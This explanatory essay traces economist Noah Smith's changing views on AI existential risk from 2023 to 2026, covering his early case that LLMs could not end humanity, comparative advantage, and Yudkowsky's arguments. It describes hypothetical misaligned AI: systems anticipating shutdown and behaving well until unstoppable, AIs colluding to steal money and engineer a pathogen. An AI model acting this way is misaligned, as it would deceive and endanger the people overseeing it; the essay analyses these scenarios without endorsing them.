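# How Noah Smith's views on AI risk changed, 2023 to 2026

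## Who Noah Smith is and what the argument is about

Noah Smith is an American economist who writes Noahpinion, a newsletter and blog about economics, technology and politics. Between March 2023 and December 2026 he published posts on whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, and his answer changed. In March 2023 he argued that the AI systems of the day had no plausible way to do so. In December 2025 he was still not very afraid of AI far smarter than people. In February 2026 he wrote that humanity was losing control of its future. Later that month he wrote that he had come to fear a catastrophe, chiefly a pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help. He has continued to fear this. In December 2026 he introduced Smith and Naam's *AI biosecurity* (2026), a conversation with the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, by calling protection against such attacks "the most pressing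 and important issue facing our species right now".

### Career and readership

Smith grew up in Texas, studied physics at college and lived in Japan for three years before starting a doctorate in economics at the University of Michigan, as he recounts in *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*. He then taught finance as an assistant professor at Stony Brook University and later wrote a column for Bloomberg Opinion. New York University's Marron Institute lists both posts in its short biography of him. He left Bloomberg in late 2021 to write his newsletter, Noahpinion, full time.

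Smith told Substack, the company that hosts Noahpinion, that the newsletter is "officially about economics" but that he can write about whatever he finds important or interesting. His 2022 post *How to write a successful Substack* describes him as a generalist who knows macroeconomics best and has also covered online communist cults, Japanese cartoons and rabbit care.

Noahpinion has a large audience for a one-person publication. MediaPost's *Substack's 20 Most Profitable Newsletters* ranked it fourteenth, with 184,000 subscribers. Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk, put the number at 441,000 by early 2026. (P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.) Substack counts people on a free mailing list as subscribers, so both figures probably include many readers who pay nothing. Smith's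 AI posts also reach Chinese readers. In September 2026 the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 ran *迎接被深度“去权”的未来*, roughly "Welcoming a future of deep disempowerment", which draws on his analysis and has a subtitle very close to the title of one of his February posts.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast, said on air that he considered the reversal news because prominent intellectuals who think about AI catastrophe almost never change their minds in public. Shapira is not neutral, since he puts the chance of doom at about 50 percent and had debated it with Smith on an earlier episode. But Smith was an unusual convert because he had no job in AI and no history in the movement that warns about it, and his readers knew him as an optimist about technology.

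Smith's distance from the field also limits what his posts can establish. He has written that he does not work in AI and is not an expert in biology, the subject his main fear now depends on. Shapira fairly described his method as taking patterns from many areas of history and applying them to the current case, but doubted that AI would follow any of them. Smith replied that nobody is an expert in things that have never happened. His posts are strongest on economic pressure and how societies respond to danger, and weakest on questions that depend on laboratory detail.

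About two in five Noahpinion posts are for paying subscribers, including three of the important ones on AI: *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) and *Here's how we're all going to die* (2026). Non-subscribers can read only the openings and what Smith later wrote about these posts in free ones. He summarized the first two in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, which explains his change of mind, and the third in the introduction to the conversation with Naam. His summaries may shift the emphasis. The free opening of the post from 13 February 2026 ends with an image of humanity sleeping next to a tiger, but Smith later wrote that the full post ended on some optimism.

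### A technology optimist who expected successors

Smith calls Noahpinion "explicitly a techno-optimist blog". He means that new technology will matter more than most people realize, and that it will usually, though not always, make humanity better off. His examples are Covid vaccines and green energy. He made the "not always" qualification before he began to worry about AI.

He brought the same attitude to the economics of AI. In Empiricrafting's *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, the hosts of an economics podcast asked him why real interest rates had not soared if a "god machine" was about to make the economy grow by 20 percent a year. People who expected to be far richer soon would borrow against that wealth now, which would push rates up. Smith answered that markets expected significant growth but nothing like a rapture, because shortages of land and energy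 would slow the conversion of digital intelligence into physical output. The hosts still found him more hopeful than skeptical, since even modest AI gave humanity a chance of escaping stagnation.

In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, Smith (2023) described himself as "very anti-doomer in general", a doomer being someone who expects disaster on a civilizational scale. He objected that exaggerated risks draw attention away from real ones and make it hard to set priorities. But he did not think AI doomers were doing much harm, because very few people believed that chatbots would kill everyone, and those few had been worrying about AI for years.

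This optimism didn't depend on humans remaining dominant. Smith grew up reading Vernor Vinge, Charles Stross, Arthur C. Clarke and Iain M. Banks, whose science fiction shows humans living alongside greater minds or giving way to them. He has said that he always believed something posthuman would replace humanity, whether godlike AIs, a hive mind or modified humans. It seemed impossible to him that humans were already as intelligent as anything could be. He assumed that the successors would belong to "the general human family" and would more likely be on our side than against us. His happy version of this future is the one in Banks's Culture novels, where AIs run civilization and look after humans, who have little left to do.

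In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) names Vinge as possibly his favorite science fiction author. In most of Vinge's stories, AI reaches a threshold, uses its abilities to make itself smarter, and becomes godlike almost at once. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this mechanism earlier, and people now call it an intelligence explosion.

In 2026, Smith gave an account of what he had always believed, and it fits his 2023 post only loosely. In that post, he wrote that a machine with the full range of human abilities did not exist and might never exist. The two statements are compatible, because humanity's successors could also be modified humans, but few readers in 2023 would have guessed that Smith expected anything to replace humans.

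### The terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to predict and produce language, including computer code. A chatbot is a program for conversing with an LLM. The model answers each message, then does nothing until the person sends another. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made chatbots the familiar form of the technology.

An agent uses the same kind of model as a chatbot. Smith defines an agent as a program that applies AI repeatedly until a task is complete. The program also gives the model tools, such as a web browser or the means to run code. An agent can therefore build a website for a user instead of explaining how to build one, as a chatbot would. In 2023 Smith used "chatbot" and "LLM" interchangeably, and he later attributed part of his error to that.

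Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can do. There is no agreed test for it. People often list abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning, and then, as Smith complained, argue about what it means to reason or plan. In his simpler account of how the idea arose, people looked at humans, decided that humans were general intelligences, and imagined a machine that could do the same things "but better". The phrase "but better" already suggests superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human. Smith also calls this ASI, for artificial superintelligence, or, more loosely, "machine god".

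Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, but developers and users can want opposite things. In his August 2026 post, Smith applies "well-aligned" to a model that does exactly what it is told, even by someone who wants to commit mass murder. A developer who had trained that model to refuse such orders would call its obedience a failure of alignment.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilization never recovers. In conversation with Shapira, Smith thought extinction would be much harder to cause than collapse, since it is difficult to kill everyone. He would not guess whether survivors of a collapse could rebuild. Disempowerment is a different outcome, in which humanity survives, perhaps in comfort, but no longer decides its own future. The Culture novels describe such a future, and Smith finds them wistful but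 not terrifying.

### The classic worry

For decades the best-known warning about AI has come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, who warns of a mind much smarter than ours with goals we did not intend. Developers train a modern AI system and see how it behaves rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may end up pursuing something that only resembled what they wanted during training. A weak system with odd goals would be a nuisance, but a superintelligent one would plan better than its makers and could anticipate their attempts to switch it off. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, more materials and nobody in the way, so such a system could have reason to harm people without hating them. In the standard illustration, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips,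 including the people. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller (Cymposium, *The Wrong Apocalypse*, 2026).

Smith tends to answer a weaker argument than this one. On the podcast he reduced Yudkowsky's reasoning to the bad inference that because nobody can rule out that an AI god will kill us, it will. Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim. They hold that most goals a trained system might acquire would leave no room for people, so we should expect to die unless we are lucky. Anyone who rejects that claim has to address where an AI's goals come from. In 2023 Smith accepted a milder worry, that we can hardly understand or predict something far smarter than we are. He compared this to the position of his pet rabbits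 when he takes them to the vet.

Many AI researchers think AI could end humanity, though few are as confident as Yudkowsky that it will. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. The median respondent gave extinction or something similarly bad a probability of 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and the average answer was between 15 and 20 percent. Cymposium reports that the audience's median estimate was 70 percent at a Harvard Book Store event with Soares in March 2026, but people who attend an event about that book are not a representative sample.

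Public interest in AI risk had meanwhile faded. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in March 2026, describes how more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, and how people then began using AI for work and school and stopped discussing the end of the world. Smith had become more worried about AI risk a month before the paper came out.

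### Three questions

Smith gives different answers to three questions that people often conflate when they argue about AI risk: whether AI will supersede people, whether it will choose to kill them, and whether people will use it to kill each other.

These three outcomes depend on different facts. Whether AI supersedes people depends on what machines can do and how many decisions people hand over to them. Whether AI chooses to kill depends on what goals AI systems develop. Whether people kill each other with AI depends on human motives, which are already known, and on how readily a capable system carries out an order to kill.

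A hospital director might expect AI to supersede her within ten years by running her hospital better than any human manager, and see no reason why it would choose to kill her patients. She can believe both things and still worry, without contradiction, that an employee with a grudge could kill patients by ordering the system to change their doses, because a perfectly obedient system would do it.

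Smith held the same combination of views by the end of February 2026. He wrote that humans were ceasing to be the most intelligent beings on the planet, but he told Shapira that a superintelligence was unlikely to kill people because it would have so little reason to. He said that "my biggest worry by far is about unaligned humans using AI". His posts therefore don't show a simple shift from calm to alarm. Alignment, in his sense of faithful obedience, would make AI less likely to turn on people of its own accord, but it would do nothing to stop a user who wants to kill them.

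Besides using AI to kill each other, people could use it to establish a lasting dictatorship. A reader raised this danger in a comment on Smith's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, warning that whoever controls the most capable systems, such as the head of an AI company, might use them to seize power. Smith had expressed the opposite hope in his post of 13 February, where by his own account he listed "fascist overlords" among the things a superintelligence might save humanity from.

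## March 2023: why Smith thought language models could not end humanity

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by the end of January 2023 and called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, as Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years, according to the think tank ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023).

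Alarm about AI followed within weeks. In February Microsoft added a chatbot, known internally as Sydney, to its search engine Bing, and the chatbot became strange and hostile in some conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes roundups of AI news, wrote in *AI #1* that people who had never worried about AI before were now "freaking out". On 20 February the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released an interview with Yudkowsky, *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023).

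Smith published "LLMs are not going to destroy the human race" in early March, with the subtitle "It's just a chatbot, dude." He wrote it partly for fun and partly to calm people down. In the comments, he said he had met enough people frightened by the progress of LLMs, and by "Evil Bing", to think a reassuring post worthwhile. He argued that LLMs are not AGI, so the old fears about AGI do not carry over to them, and that even considered on their own terms, LLMs have no plausible way to kill everyone.

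### Fluent talk and the missing arm

Smith first considered the fear that AGI would be unpredictable. A superintelligence might decide to exterminate humanity, or it might prefer to play video games, and he saw no way to estimate the probability of either. He thought people who had held this fear for years were now applying it to LLMs out of habit.

He then explained why people make this mistake so easily. We usually judge people's intelligence by talking to them. This works because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who is sharp in conversation can generally also learn some physics, tell fact from fiction and look after their own long-term interests. Smith argued that the same test does not work for software. The LLMs of early 2023 could hold a conversation but could not do physics, play the board game Go or make art, and engineers had to use a different model for each of those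 tasks. He compared LLMs to the old gag of a fake hand in a sleeve. We assume that a program that talks well has a mind like ours behind it, just as we assume that the hand is attached to an arm.

The comparison is a good warning against inferring general ability from fluency, but it supports less than Smith wanted. If a machine can be good at one task and bad at another, we can infer little about its strengths from its weaknesses, so showing that LLMs are not AGI doesn't show that they are harmless. A program could be hopeless at Go and excellent at breaking into computers.

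Smith also argued that LLMs lacked autonomy. The AIs of science fiction think all the time, which lets them decide to act, but an LLM computed only when a person asked it for something. Somebody could leave one running, but Smith thought this would be expensive, and he could not see what the model would do except produce more and more text. He thought humans act spontaneously because sights, sounds, conversations and their own thoughts reach them constantly, whereas an LLM received one narrow kind of input at moments that people chose. Engineers might one day build a machine with many senses that was always thinking, but he thought LLMs were nowhere near that.

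He tested this on a disaster scenario, partly from Yudkowsky, in which several AIs cooperate like a terrorist network. They steal millions of dollars from a bank, pose as a university or research group, and get an unsuspecting laboratory to build a super bacterium. Then they pay someone to release it, and half of humanity dies. Smith answered that an LLM cannot connect to a banking system or disguise its internet address "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do".

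Finally, he doubted that LLMs were bringing AGI any closer than it had been five or ten years earlier. He thought engineers might eventually build an AGI by combining many specialized programs with a good method for choosing between them, but that an LLM on its own was not an AGI and might not even be progress toward one.

### Six ways for humanity to die

For his second argument Smith worked backward. He listed the ways in which humanity could die within a fairly short time, then asked how an LLM could bring each of them about. There were six:

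- nuclear war
- bioweapons
- other weapons or events of mass destruction, such as an asteroid strike
- mass suicide
- extermination by robots
- a major environmental catastrophe

This way of arguing is useful because a critic can challenge it specifically, by naming a route missing from the list or showing that Smith ruled one out too quickly. Some readers thought he had been too generous to the pessimists. One commented that everything on the list except asteroids would damage civilization but leave survivors.

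Smith first considered nuclear war. For a chatbot to control nuclear weapons, he argued, the officer with the launch codes would have to ask Bing whether to fire and then follow its advice. He granted that people could be that stupid, but thought they were much more likely to make the simpler mistake of deciding to launch the missiles themselves. He saw a real risk that a government might give control of its arsenal to another kind of AI, one that processed numerical data instead of writing paragraphs, but he did not think LLMs increased that risk.

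A reader replied that hackers might start a nuclear war without controlling the launch. They might feed false data into a country's warning systems, so that it believed it was under attack and fired back. The reader wrote that Israel had done something similar on a smaller scale when it took over Syria's air defense systems to hide an air raid. Hackers might also expose missile locations or response plans, which would weaken the deterrence that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. Smith did not discuss hacking in connection with nuclear weapons, but he had already ruled it out for LLMs when he considered the bank robbery.

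He made much the same argument about killer robots. He wrote that robots do not act by reading and interpreting text, so an LLM could give instructions to a human but not to a robot. Anyone foolish enough to build robots that took orders from a chatbot, he argued, could cause a catastrophe in some easier way.

Smith conceded more about weapons of mass destruction, including bioweapons. He said an LLM could "probably" teach terrorists or rogue states to make them. He joked that he hoped terrorists would try, because chatbots make things up so often that the terrorists might blow themselves up. Even if the instructions were correct, he argued, the model must have learned them from websites, books or papers, where a determined person could have found them without it. The LLM would be acting as a search engine, and good search engines already existed. He thought that helping terrorists find answers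 twice as fast would make no difference to existential risk.

The remaining danger was that an LLM might persuade people to start wars, commit terrorism or mass suicide, or wreck the environment. Smith thought this technically possible but unlikely, because the model would need an autonomy that LLMs lacked. His main reply was that cults, drugs, charismatic despots and social media trolls already lead people to do terrible things. He argued that if one persuasive voice or one bribe can defeat the safeguards around the deadliest weapons, somebody will eventually defeat them, with or without LLMs. He concluded that governments should make the control of those weapons robust to human craziness and error, and that slowing down AI would not address the real problem.

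He added that people would notice a murderous LLM before it destroyed humanity, unless that was among the very first bad things it talked people into. It might first persuade someone to bet all their money on one stock, or to cut off a leg, and organizations would hear about this and be on their guard. People already knew that chatbots lied and could quickly start to "act evil", and Smith did not think it was a big leap for them to learn that some now did so unprompted.

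### What Smith conceded

Smith's argument applied only to LLMs. He wrote that AGI might kill us if anyone ever built it, and he allowed that an autonomous AI with several functions might be able to end humanity without being an AGI. He insisted that LLMs were neither AGI nor autonomous AIs of this kind.

Smith's second concession matters more for judging the post. He held that an LLM could not plausibly end humanity even if it gained autonomy, but that an autonomous AI with several functions perhaps could. The two systems differ in what they can do besides talk. His reassurance therefore held only while language models lacked tools, and engineers were already adding tools to them.

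A reader raised this in the comments by asking about Toolformer, a February 2023 research project in which an LLM learned to use outside tools such as a calculator and a search engine. The reader asked how the post would change if one of those tools could run code that the model had written. Smith replied that Toolformer was a step toward the multi-functional AI he had been talking about. Another reader answered that this was how LLMs bring AGI closer, which Smith had doubted in the post. In his reply, however, Smith had agreed that researchers were using an LLM to build toward the kind of system he thought might be dangerous.

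### Premises that described the products of early 2023

Much of Smith's case depended on his claims that LLMs only talk, that they talk only when asked, and that they cannot act on other systems. These claims fairly described the chatbots most people knew, but those were products that companies could change.

The idea that a program that only produces words can do little harm was popular that month. Zvi added it to a running list of bad arguments about AI risk in *AI #3*. He was responding to the investor Marc Andreessen, but his reply also applies to Smith. He wrote that words can persuade people, which is dangerous enough, and can also be code that runs or commands that operate a website. Smith accepted this point in 2026, when he wrote that he had overlooked the fact that code is just another language.

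Evidence against Smith's claim about robots already existed on the day readers first saw it. Google had just released PaLM-E, a language model that also takes in images and other sensor data and can direct a robot. Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, reported that adding more sensory inputs to an LLM produced a lot of transfer learning, meaning that what the model learned from one kind of data helped it with another. This finding also weakened Smith's point about narrow inputs. On 8 March, commenters told him about PaLM-E and a Microsoft project in which an LLM wrote the control code for a real drone. One of them granted that these systems mostly followed orders and were not yet agents, but thought making them autonomous would take only a little more work.

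Smith had written that nobody knew how to give an LLM autonomy. By April 2023 hobbyists were experimenting with AutoGPT, a program that gives an LLM a goal and then prompts it repeatedly without waiting for a person. It worked badly, and some people blamed the underlying model. A commenter on Zvi's *AI #8* thought it was far too early to conclude that. The commenter wrote that such programs would become capable with a billion dollars and the best engineers, and that an LLM with robots, internet access and the freedom to act would be much more dangerous than an LLM alone. Smith was right that the autonomous LLMs of 2023 could do little, but he was wrong to treat autonomy as something that would need a different kind of AI.

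A reader also gave an economic reason to expect the change. AI that works alone is more useful than AI that somebody has to supervise, so a homework helper would grow into a tutor and then a teacher, and a coding assistant into a research engineer. Financial firms had already let trading algorithms run too fast for humans to oversee, which occasionally caused crashes. The reader expected the need for human oversight to hold AI back for a while, perhaps for decades, but saw huge profits for anyone who could remove that need. Smith had mentioned only the cost of leaving a model running, but companies would have reason to pay it once the work was worth more than the electricity and the chips.

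### Premises meant to last

Other parts of Smith's argument did not depend on what LLMs could do in early 2023, so better products would not automatically refute them. He believed that an LLM provides nothing important that a search engine can't find, that any weapon people can be persuaded to set off will be set off sooner or later even without LLMs, and that small harms give warning of large ones.

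The comparison with a search engine has two weak points. First, Smith assumed that finding the right document is the hard part of making a weapon. For an untrained person, understanding the document and noticing what has gone wrong may be much harder, and a tutor who answers questions at every step helps with that in a way a list of links does not. Second, the number of people who can make a weapon matters more than how fast an expert can look up the method. If one would-be killer in a million could have managed alone, and one in ten thousand could manage with help, there are a hundred times as many dangerous people, even though no secret information has been revealed.

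Smith also assumed that a model can only repeat what somebody has already written, so his argument doesn't cover a model that designs something new. Readers disagreed about whether that was possible in biology. One noted that the AIs in the bank robbery scenario would have to solve the hard problem of working out which DNA sequences make a super pathogen. Another thought this close to impossible, because even a very great intelligence would need to run many new experiments, and those would attract suspicion. A third was less sure that the existing data were insufficient, since the smallpox genome was already known. The need for experiments is a better argument than the one in Smith's post, because it would apply even to a very capable model. It is also the part of the argument that later evidence bears on most.

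In his reply about persuasion, Smith doesn't consider how soon a catastrophe might happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human madness alone gives a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. Over a century, the chance is about 10 percent. If persuasive machines raised the yearly figure to 1 percent, the chance over a century would be about 63 percent. Disaster comes eventually in both cases if nothing changes, but in the first case humanity probably has generations to improve its safeguards. Smith was right that weapons should be secure against human folly, but while they are still insecure, a new source of folly could still matter.

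Smith held on to the early-warning argument longest. In 2026 he told Shapira that people do not really understand a big danger until a small version of it happens. The reaction to Bing gives him some support, since a chatbot that did little worse than insult its users made many people worry about AI for the first time. But the argument is weaker for a system that could anticipate its makers' attempts to switch it off, as in Yudkowsky's warning, because that system would have reason to behave well until they no longer could. The argument also fails when a human user has the malicious intent, because a model that helps a murderer may never have been asked to do anything alarming before.

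### The objection that nobody feared the chatbot

Many readers thought Smith was arguing against the wrong claim. One comment on his post called the claim that LLMs would destroy the world a straw man that almost nobody in AI safety believed. Another said LLMs had shown people who worried about AI that it was improving quickly, that competition was pushing large companies to take risks, and that an artificial agent's behavior was hard to control. On this view, ChatGPT was alarming as a milestone in AI's development, and showing that it was harmless would not show that later systems would be.

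Public statements at the time support these readers. Yudkowsky had told Bankless that "this thing alone cannot end the world", and that he feared what the large sums being invested in AI would eventually produce. Smith knew this, since he wrote in the post that Yudkowsky would not call current products the superintelligences that will destroy us. The open letter asking for a pause, published later in March, also concerned models that did not exist yet. It urged AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

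Smith had described the people raising the alarm as "a few folks in and around the tech industry". By the end of May that was no longer accurate. Goudarzi reported that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI.

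Smith replied that his readers had missed his main point. He did not think intelligence was a single scale with chatbots partway along it and AGI further on, which is what calling LLMs a step toward AGI assumes. If an LLM differs from an AGI in kind, then improving it only makes it better at talking, and we can't use its progress to predict when a machine will be able to plan or act.

This was a serious position in early 2023, and some AI researchers also suspected that LLMs were a dead end. But there was already evidence against it. One reader pointed out that LLMs had become decent translators as they grew, though nobody had trained them specifically to translate. Smith had said that engineers would need to add separate programs for other skills, but here a single system had picked up a new skill without one. The same reader asked whether Smith would change his mind if a unified model began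 to answer physics questions correctly, or would just demand research-level physics instead. Others argued that LLMs could matter even as one part of a larger system. For example, the system could turn a camera's picture into a written description, and an LLM could use that description to write a plan for a robot to carry out.

Smith also told his readers that AGI was still close to science fiction and that he doubted anyone could reach solid conclusions about it. A reader who agreed compared the pessimists to someone who never opens the blinds in case a sniper is waiting outside. Another replied that the comparison works only if the danger is as improbable as the sniper, and that many people who worried about AI put the chance of AGI by 2120 above 10 percent. Uncertainty about AGI is a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's confidence that it will kill everyone, but not a reason to think the chance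 is small. Smith himself had written that AGI might kill us.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made a more general version of the readers' complaint. If people can foresee that AI will advance and that they will find the advance frightening, they should be somewhat frightened already. In probability theory, a consistent person's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. Suppose someone sees a 50 percent chance that capable, autonomous AI will arrive, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent if it did. That person cannot consistently put the risk below 5 percent now, even if today's chatbots are harmless.

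Smith had not offered an estimate of that kind. He told his critics that he hoped Yudkowsky and his allies would keep worrying about AGI, because "someone has to". He added that he had some thoughts about AGI alignment "and how it relates to rabbits", which he would write up another day.

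## 2024 and 2025: trade with machines and the case for peaceful coexistence

Smith's next important post on AI, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024), appeared on 17 March 2024 and was about wages. A year earlier he had called AGI close to science fiction, but now he granted for the sake of argument that AI might one day do every conceivable task better than any human. He still thought most people might keep well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024. The post does not deal with extinction, but Smith explained in detail how people could live alongside machines that outclass them, and he described a condition under which people would starve.

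Most of the engineers, founders and investors Smith knew in the AI industry expected machines to take over one human task after another until labor was worth very little. Smith countered that past automation had not had this effect. After inflation, the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, and people had moved into work that did not exist in 1950, such as digital media marketing and dance therapy. But earlier machines could do only some tasks, so this history is weak evidence about a machine that can do all of them. For that case, Smith turned to an idea from international trade theory.

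### Why the better worker does not take every job

Someone has an absolute advantage in a task if they do it better than others, and a comparative advantage if they give up less than others to do it. What they give up is the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of the same time or machine. Smith borrowed an example from an economics textbook, in which a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but employs him or her anyway, because typing would take time away from far more lucrative deals.

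With AI, the scarce thing is computing power instead of the venture capitalist's time. Smith's example, which he kept in Noahpinion's 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, concerns a fixed amount of it. An AI that uses this computing power for an hour-long doctor's appointment produces $1,000 of value. If it does electrical engineering instead, it produces $2,000. A human doctor produces only $200 of value in the same appointment. Suppose also, since Smith gives no figure for this, that she would produce $50 as an engineer. There are then two ways to divide the work:

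| Division of work | Value from the AI | Value from the human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sees the patient, human does the engineering | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |
| AI does the engineering, human sees the patient | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The AI is five times better than the human as a doctor and forty times better as an engineer. But each appointment uses computing power that could produce $2,000 of engineering, so using the AI as a doctor loses a net $1,000. The human gives up only $50 of engineering when she sees the patient. She keeps her job because an engineering firm would outbid the clinic for the computing power.

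This works only while computing power is scarce. With twice as much, the AI could do the engineering and see the patient, and the human would have to find other work. Technologists told Smith that computing would become so cheap that his argument would fail in this way. He answered that it would hold however abundant computing became, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society finds more valuable things for AI to do, and so the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else keeps rising.

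Smith is right that the owners of a finite amount of computing power will reserve it for its most valuable uses and leave something for people to do. But people may not earn much for doing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI does five times as much of a job per hour as a person, and that an hour of computing rents for $50. No employer will pay the person more than $10 an hour. She may have a comparative advantage in the job and still be unable to pay her rent. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026), a reply to another optimist named Oks, makes the same objection, that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while wages collapsed and most of the gains went to the owners of capital.

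Smith hoped that wages would rise. If AI made the economy grow by 10 or 20 percent a year, and output per person reached $10 million, he thought rich people would happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But he also recommended a less optimistic formal model by Korinek and Suh. As Smith describes it, people and machines complement each other until machines can do the last human task. People then become poor substitutes for machines and can no longer charge extra for their skills, so wages suddenly drop, though not to zero. Wages rise sharply in the model when a few tasks remain that only humans can do, but Smith had set out to imagine a world with no such tasks.

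Smith also worried that a few owners of AI might become quadrillionaires while doctors and hairdressers got a 10 percent raise, and that comparative advantage might shift faster than people could retrain. He imagined AI taking over medicine for ten years, the medical schools closing, and humans then being needed as doctors again once the computing power was more valuable elsewhere.

### Bidding against people for energy and land

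Many readers took the post as a promise that everyone would keep a good job. In his introduction to the repost, Smith said he had claimed only that this was possible. That outcome depended on something that limits the quantity of AI without also limiting people. Computing power is such a limit because human brains and muscles don't use any, but energy isn't, because people need it too.

If the owners of AI could make more of it simply by using more energy, they would bid against everyone else for that energy. If a household can pay at most 50 cents for a unit of electricity and a data center can earn $2 from it, the data center will outbid the household. At high enough prices, people could not afford fuel, manufactured goods or food. Smith acknowledged that in these conditions it "could make economic sense to starve human beings" to produce more AI.

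Horses could similarly still pull things after motor vehicles arrived, but the city land under their stables and the labor of looking after them had become worth more in other uses, so people sent them to the glue factory. Smith also gave two human examples, in which markets moved local resources to rich people far away. Agricultural companies use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves local households short, and cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s.

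Smith doubted that AI would lead to anything so extreme, partly because energy is not what makes computing expensive. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, while energy prices have not changed much. This is good evidence about the current industry, but an AI that beat humans at every task would also beat them at designing and building chip factories. If it made computing power easy to produce, energy and land would become the limits. Smith later told Empiricrafting's hosts that shortages of energy and land were reasons AI would not cause runaway growth. In the jobs post, he had treated energy and land as things people might lose.

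He also expected governments to intervene, by taxing the owners of AI or capping the resources it uses, because societies generally don't let a few people own everything while everyone else dies. By 2026 he was putting more weight on the need for intervention. He wrote in the Noahpinion repost that the real economic danger was AI taking the land and energy people need, rather than their jobs. He wanted laws to limit data centers, though perhaps not the hard cap Senator Bernie Sanders was advocating.

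A government can protect people in this way only while people control it. Smith assumed that people would keep that control, own the AI and receive the profits. He mentioned that AI might one day "successfully demand ownership of its own means of production", and that a few owners with armies of robots might overthrow governments, which he thought unlikely. In either case, people would still have a comparative advantage in something, but nobody could stop a stronger party from taking their energy and land.

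### The Christmas party

On 15 December 2025 Smith published *My thoughts on AI safety*. At a Christmas party that day, some people who think about AI safety for a living had drawn him into a serious discussion of their field. He normally had little to add to such conversations, because he thought nobody could know what a godlike AI would do. He compared trying to predict this to ants five million years ago asking what humans, who did not yet exist, would do to their anthills in 2025. To his astonishment, the researchers found some of his ideas new and interesting, so he wrote them up. He promised to explain why he was "not very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity", then how to reduce the risk further, and finally what did scare him about AI.

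In a debate with Shapira that month, Smith put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 0.1 percent. He later said he might have put the chance of civilization collapsing at 1 percent.

Smith's extinction figure of 0.1 percent is hard to reconcile with the ant analogy. If nobody can know what a superintelligence would do, nobody can be 99.9 percent sure that it would spare us. Suppose Smith was 95 percent confident in his reasons for optimism, and that the chance of extinction was zero if they were right and 10 percent if they were wrong. The overall chance would be 0.5 percent, five times his figure.

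### Smith's answer to Yudkowsky and Soares

The post's opening includes a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book combines the idea of an intelligence explosion with the classic worry that AI will have unintended goals. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces this reasoning back to Good and Bostrom. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligent AI and want governments to enforce an international ban.

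In his reply, Smith did not dispute the chain of reasoning and agreed that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but he objected to the conclusion that we should therefore never invent one. That conclusion reminded him of the science fiction writer Gregory Benford's advice to "never do anything for the first time". He argued that people can imagine many technologies leading to catastrophe: genetic engineering might kill us, social media might cause societies to collapse, and video games might absorb people so much that they stop having children. Smith thought universal literacy and lower child mortality might already have doomed humanity to dwindle away in comfort. He wrote that if our ancestors had been as afraid of agriculture, we would still be hunter-gatherers.

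The point about dwindling away is a good one, because giving up AI would not make humanity safe. The rest of the reply works only if superintelligence is like other risky inventions. Smith wrote that it might kill us all, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would unless we were lucky. If they are right, refusing to build it is sensible rather than timid.

Governments can also restrict one technology without giving up on progress, as they did with nuclear weapons. Smith approves of the result. He told Shapira that arms reductions had left the world with too few warheads to bring down civilization. Two months later, his own fears centered on synthetic biology, another technology on his list.

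Smith accepted that anyone who wanted to be certain of avoiding death by superintelligence should imprison everybody who tried to build one, as the Turing police do in the novel *Neuromancer*. He therefore disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how likely the disaster is, and he needed a reason to think it unlikely.

### Would a superintelligence prefer peace?

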